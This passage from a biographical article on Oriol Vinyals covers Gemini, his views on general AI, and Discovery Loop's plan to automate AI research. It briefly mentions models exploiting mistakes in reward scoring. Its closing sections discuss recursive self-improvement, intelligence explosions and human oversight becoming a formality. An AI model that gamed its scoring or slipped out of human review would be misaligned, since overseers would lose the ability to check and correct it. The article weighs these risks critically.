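Google used some of Vinyals's earlier research to build Gemini. The models come in a large version, Pro, and a faster and cheaper one, Flash. He said he had not expected each new Flash to keep matching or beating the previous generation's Pro, and he credited distillation for this. The method had become simpler since 2015, with one very good teacher model replacing the group of networks, but it had otherwise changed only modestly.

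Evaluation had been harder than Vinyals expected. Test questions can leak into the training data, and a good score does not guarantee that users will think the model is good.

#### The Mathematical Olympiad

His favourite example of a general model replacing specialised ones is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In the honorary doctorate speech that UPC published, he said that DeepMind had needed two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach silver-medal standard in 2024. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. The systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold.

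In 2025 the company entered one general model, a version of Gemini with a reasoning mode called Deep Think. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. A few weeks later it reached gold standard at the ICPC, a university programming contest. Vinyals said that as a student he could only admire people who won such medals, so it was comforting to have helped build a system that could win them.

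The example is a good one, since one model did replace two, but Vinyals overstated it when he told the audience in Barcelona that anyone who visited Gemini's website would get the same system. The Deep Think that subscribers got in August 2025 was a faster variant, which Google rated at bronze level. Google had also prepared the contest version with a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

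### Honours

MIT Technology Review named Vinyals one of its Innovators Under 35 in 2016, in the artificial intelligence and robotics category. He was a programme chair of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2017 and 2018. According to his Google Research biography, he has also served many terms as an area chair at two others, NeurIPS and ICML. UPC gave him an honorary doctorate on 26 November 2025. It had awarded only 46 by June 2026, and the other recipients listed in UPC's *Honorary doctorates* include the physicist Kip Thorne and the computer scientists Barbara Liskov and Margaret Hamilton.

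### His views on the path to general AI

On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2024, Vinyals compared large models to a computer's central processor. He said the next step after chatbots was to give the models a "digital body" so that they could act (quoted in The Decoder). This meant letting a model search the web, run code it had written and use a browser.

Vinyals used StarCraft to illustrate what a general agent could do. According to Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024), he said that such an agent, unlike AlphaStar, could read the forums, watch videos, download the game and practise, then email him a few weeks later to suggest a match.

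#### Why larger models were not enough

Interest in agents came partly from the diminishing returns of simply making models larger. Each further improvement of the same size required a model about ten times larger. Vinyals compared this to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a huge difference but ten more minutes after seven hours make none.

Text was also running short, which is a serious problem because, under the Chinchilla rule, a model twice the size needs twice the text. He thought a model could get round this by rewriting existing text in new ways, learning more from video, or spending longer on each answer.

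Reinforcement learning could help too, but language lacks the clear rewards of a game. No test for a good poem is as firm as checking who won at chess, so developers train a second model to score the first model's output, and the first model learns to exploit the scoring mistakes. Vinyals therefore expected superhuman results to come first in areas of science where success is easy to define, as it was for AlphaFold.

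#### Memory and learning from experience

In 2024 Vinyals described three kinds of memory for a model. Its weights hold what it learned in training, a search engine lets it look up exact records, and its context, the material it can process at one time, serves as working memory. Gemini's context reached millions of tokens that year, enough to hold a long film.

He returned to the subject in May 2026, the day after Google's annual developer conference, in Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. He discussed how a model should remember a particular user or project. One option is to keep training the model, which changes its weights. Vinyals preferred to let it keep notes in something like a file system, which he thought more practical for a service with many users. If everyone shares the same weights, one running copy can serve many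 people, whereas personal weights would mean storing and loading a different version for each user.

This is slightly at odds with his other main point. He thought the real aim of training after the first, imitative stage should be the ability to learn new rules, adapt to new surroundings and improve with experience, and that this mattered more than producing a champion at mathematics or programming (Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026)). A model can read in its notes what happened last time, but it is less clear that notes can make it more skilled, as practice did for AlphaStar by changing its weights. His position works if a model is good enough at learning from what it reads, which is largely what he wanted training to achieve.

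Video models could already produce convincing scenes and alter them on request, but he did not think they had yet had their "GPT moment", when training on video and images alone would give them the kind of understanding that language models got from text. His test case was whether a model could work out the law of gravity from video alone. Even measuring this is difficult, because a model also trained on text about gravity can repeat the explanation.

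#### The moving bar for AGI

Vinyals has long been optimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In December 2022 an El País headline quoted him as saying that our generation would see AI equal or surpass human intelligence. Two years later he thought it was "getting pretty close". If somebody had shown him 2024's models five or ten years earlier and said they came from a secret laboratory, he would have concluded that AGI had arrived or was very near.

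By May 2026 he believed that in some meaningful sense it might already be here and that people kept raising the standard. He has a point, since few people in 2016 would have denied the label to a program that could write software and discuss law. But first impressions tend to be too generous. Vinyals said in 2024 that the closer one gets to these systems, the more faults one finds, such as their tendency to make things up. In 2026 he thought the most important thing still missing was the ability to keep learning from real experience.

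## Discovery Loop and his views on AI that does research

A little over eight months before he left Google, Vinyals asked in his honorary doctorate speech in Barcelona whether AI researchers were designing their own obsolescence, which he called the "builder's dilemma". He said he wanted to challenge the common assumption that AI will change every job except those of the people who build it.

### The builder's dilemma

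AI researchers try to teach machines the rules, logic and even intuition they use in their own work, and Vinyals thought it natural, and even necessary, to then apply those machines to AI research. In the speech, which UPC published, he described the result as an "AI scientist", a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, analyses the data and draws conclusions by itself. It could automate the kind of work that took large teams years on AlphaFold and Gemini. Its developers would give it full access to computers, data centres and the internet, and he did not discuss limits on that access.

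Some of this was already happening on his team at Google DeepMind. An agent could often build a working prototype faster than a person could make slides pitching the idea. Another agent had read a scientific paper, then generated and tested an idea that improved on it. Vinyals told Ara that his own AI assistant read his team's shared documents, pointed out promising ideas and suggested whom he should talk to about them.

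His most ambitious example was an internal agent that the team had asked to rediscover AlphaFold in hours. It read papers, refined a plan, downloaded data, invented and named a network design, and began to write and debug the code. It had not succeeded, but Vinyals said the only question left was when an AI would. He said the agent worked without external input, but it could read the literature, and AlphaFold's design has been public since 2021, which makes the test less demanding than it sounds. Rebuilding a known solution would show great engineering skill, but it would be weak evidence that the agent could have found the solution first.

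His answer to the dilemma was a confident no. When he began his doctorate, a Berkeley professor told him that 90% of the work was asking the right question, and Vinyals thinks people will keep doing that part. He expects scientists to run fewer experiments and spend more time deciding what to investigate. He also expects AI scientists to make research more accessible, so that anyone in his audience could become a scientist.

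This is only partly reassuring. His definition of an AI scientist includes forming hypotheses, and he told the same audience that systems capable of genuinely creative hypotheses were close. People would still decide which problems matter, but that work, though important, may not need many researchers. Scientists also learn to recognise a good question largely by running experiments, so it is unclear how the next generation would develop that judgment.

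### Misuse, errors and consciousness

In the speech, Vinyals briefly acknowledged critical challenges and uncertainty about how the tools would develop, then returned to their benefits. He discussed the risks in more detail with Ara that December.

He believed every technology has good and bad uses. A student at a leading university might use AI to avoid learning, but someone who lives hours from the nearest university could use it as a personal tutor. He said Google tested its tools and looked for possible problems before releasing them.

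The interviewer then raised people who had married an AI, or had killed themselves after a chatbot's advice. Vinyals replied that any widely used tool carries a danger of dual use and that a minority would always fall into extreme cases, but that the most common uses were positive. "Dual use" fits the second example poorly, because the term normally describes a tool that someone turns to a harmful purpose, whereas a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a person in distress is a faulty product. A small minority can also be many people at this scale. According to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, so a harm that reached one user in a million would reach about 950 people.

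He was more cautious about AI's errors. He argued that people still need knowledge of their own, because someone who has learned everything about algebra from an AI cannot tell when it gets algebra wrong. He praised Ferran Marquès, a UPC professor who gives students two AI-generated solutions in an exam and asks them to find the mistakes. Vinyals expected such mistakes to disappear eventually.

Vinyals said that Google's sixth-generation chips needed about a thirtieth of the power that its second-generation chips needed for the same computation. He also said that demand for AI was growing exponentially, so more efficient chips will not necessarily reduce total energy consumption.

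He described his view of machine consciousness as pragmatic and offered no test for whether a model is conscious. The models did not feel conscious to him when he used them, but he thought later ones might have some level of consciousness.

Eduard Alarcón, the professor who gave the oration at the Barcelona ceremony, said that UNESCO and manifestos by prominent figures such as Vinyals were calling for red lines, or limits to prevent unacceptable risks from AI. Alarcón did not name a manifesto, and Vinyals did not mention red lines in his own speech, so the remark is weak evidence that Vinyals supports any particular policy.

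### Leaving Google

Vinyals left on 5 August 2026 with Jeff Dean, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had helped create much of the software that lets Google's data centres work as one large computer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named only Dean and Ghemawat in his announcement. The new company's website, which went live the same day, listed all four as founders.

In a farewell post on X, Vinyals recalled that he had joined Google after "a quick email exchange" with Dean, and wrote that Dean was now "challenging me to take the next leap". He said less about why he wanted to go. The four founders told Wired that the idea for the company had come together only weeks earlier, and they had no staff or office. But the company's aim was close to the AI scientist Vinyals had described in Barcelona, so he would be working on a similar subject.

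Google DeepMind also changed leaders that day. Demis Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been overseeing Gemini's direction with the co-leads, took over and became responsible for Gemini 4. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%, but investors were reacting to all of this news at once, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to Vinyals leaving.

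The parting seems to have been friendly, at least financially. Alphabet took a stake of undisclosed size in Discovery Loop, and Google agreed to supply the company's computing power for the first year. Google also wants a joint research framework on machine learning systems. The arrangement gives Google a share in any success, and Discovery Loop will at first depend on Google for computing power, the resource it needs most.

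Dean is chief executive. Vinyals is a co-founder, and neither the company's launch page nor its December announcement gives him a more specific title. He is also a partner in 224 Ventures, a fund for young AI companies that he joined with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The fund has more than $100 million in assets and usually invests $1 million to $5 million at a time, according to *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026).

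### How the company's method works

The founders think that science is slow mainly because people have to carry out its experiments one after another. Discovery Loop's launch page divides the work into a loop, which AI agents are meant to run from beginning to end:

1. An agent proposes an experiment, such as a change to the way a neural network handles long documents.
2. It writes the code and runs the experiment.
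3. It examines the results, for instance by comparing the new network's error and running cost with the old one's.
4. It uses what it has learned to refine the idea or choose another, and starts again.

The company wants to run thousands of these experiments at the same time. If each took a day, a researcher would need almost three years to run a thousand in sequence, but agents with enough processors could finish them all in a day. Agents would save less time when one experiment depends on the result of another, which is common in research.

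Running so many experiments also makes the third step harder. If a thousand proposed changes are all useless, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, about fifty will appear to work. The agents would have to repeat the promising experiments on fresh data before building on them, or false discoveries would accumulate.

Discovery Loop will start with machine learning, using whatever its agents discover to improve its own models and computer systems before it moves to other fields. This is a sensible place to start because an experiment on a neural network needs only computers and usually gives a numerical result, while testing a new medicine needs laboratories and patients and may take years. Le told Wired that the agents might discover a different Transformer architecture.

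The founders believe the approach can work for any "learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science or engineering, though much work in those fields doesn't meet that condition. Vinyals had pointed out that models learn to exploit mistakes in how people score them, and an agent that runs its own experiments would have many chances to do so.

He also identified coming up with new ideas to try as the weakest step. He told Wired that the company would have to concentrate on it because models were not yet "super strong" at it. In Barcelona, he had told his audience that asking the right question would remain a human job. That answer to the builder's dilemma is now less secure, because Discovery Loop is working on the nearest thing to asking the right question that a machine can do.

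### The first four months

Discovery Loop announced on 2 December 2026 that it had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, a start-up's first major investment. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and more than 200 individuals also invested, including LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, Vinyals's co-author on distillation. The company did not disclose its valuation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, notes that Business Insider had reported talks in August at a valuation of about $10 billion.

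By the company's own account in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), it has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models, its infrastructure and smaller problems that it will need to solve later. That is roughly forty loops a day since the launch. Within days of starting, the team had built its own system for recording changes to code, another for storing files across many machines, and a scheduler that decides when and where each experiment runs. These, along with a shared set of coding tools, let the company use the results of its experiments to improve its systems automatically.

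The number of loops shows that the system runs, but Dean does not say how many produced an improvement or how large the improvements were. He says the company is at least ten times as productive per person as others the team has seen, "based on various metrics", but does not name the metrics. A few other companies have seen early results.

Discovery Loop's plan fits the description of "recursive self-improvement", in which each version of an AI helps to build the next, though neither the launch page nor Dean's post uses the term. Jacobs and Rosenberg, partners at Radical Ventures, come close to it in *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, where they write that the AI "iterates recursively". Jacobs also has a seat on Discovery Loop's board.

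### The dispute over automating AI research

The main worry about this kind of work is that it could speed up by itself, because better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that companies are on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that this could compress years of progress into months or less, though it calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary.

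Whether it happens depends heavily on which parts of the work stay slow. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research a third faster for the next. The table shows two invented cases. In the first, every part of the work gets faster. In the second, training runs take 4 of the 12 months and never get shorter.

| Generation | Everything speeds up | Four months stay fixed |
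|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 9.3 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 10 | 0.3 months | 4.2 months |

In the first case, all future generations together take less than 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months, however many there are. In the second, progress speeds up to about three times its starting pace and then stays there. Real research could slow down further if good ideas became harder to find. Discovery Loop is trying to remove one of these bottlenecks with its plan to run experiments in parallel, and another with its work on new ideas.

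Even the second case could be dangerous if safeguards did not keep up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. This is plausible because an agent can measure in hours whether a change makes a model more capable, while legislators and safety researchers need much longer to understand what the model might do. The paper also warns that a company could turn a lead of a few months over its rival into a decisive one.

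People may also lose track of what their systems are doing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a threshold of human understanding below which oversight becomes a formality. A supervisor may still approve each result, but approval means little when hundreds or thousands of agents produce more code than anyone can review. Vinyals's point about algebra applies here on a larger scale, since people who have learned everything from the machine cannot check it. Discovery Loop, which has 43 people and wants to run thousands of experiments at once, will face this problem early.

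The same paper cites a small survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for such research. One said that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the explosion people feared.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has proposed speed limits instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and for risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. He opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks that AI's benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not build it first. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones,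 and the delay may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Such a short pause after each new model might do little to slow the steady improvements to code and infrastructure that Discovery Loop's agents make between models.

The founders argue that slow science also harms people. They want to work towards goals such as better medicines, cheap solar power and clean water, and they say that faster research would bring the benefits to everyone sooner. AlphaFold is the best example of what they mean. In Barcelona, Vinyals repeated Hassabis's estimate that it had done "a billion years of PhD time" in one year by predicting the structures of 200 million proteins. The figure assumes that each protein would have taken a student five years, but AlphaFold saved an enormous amount of time on any reasonable assumption.

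AlphaFold is a better argument for using AI in science than for automating AI research, because people designed it and it could only predict protein structures. The founders would reply that a general system could produce many AlphaFolds, one for each field, without years of work by a large team. That may be right, but their plan starts with the work on machine learning, which carries the risk of an intelligence explosion, while most of the public benefit depends on later work in medicine and energy.

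Vinyals's hope that anyone could become a scientist is also in some tension with the launch page's vision of "a handful of people" who outperform massive teams. Both could happen if the company made its tools widely available. Otherwise, a few people with a lot of computing power would gain the most, and the paper on intelligence explosions lists weaker checks on power among its main dangers.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Anthropic has the same legal form but takes a quite different approach to self-improving AI. Neither Discovery Loop's launch page nor Dean's December post mentions a safety policy, outside evaluators or any limit on how far the agents may improve the company's own systems.
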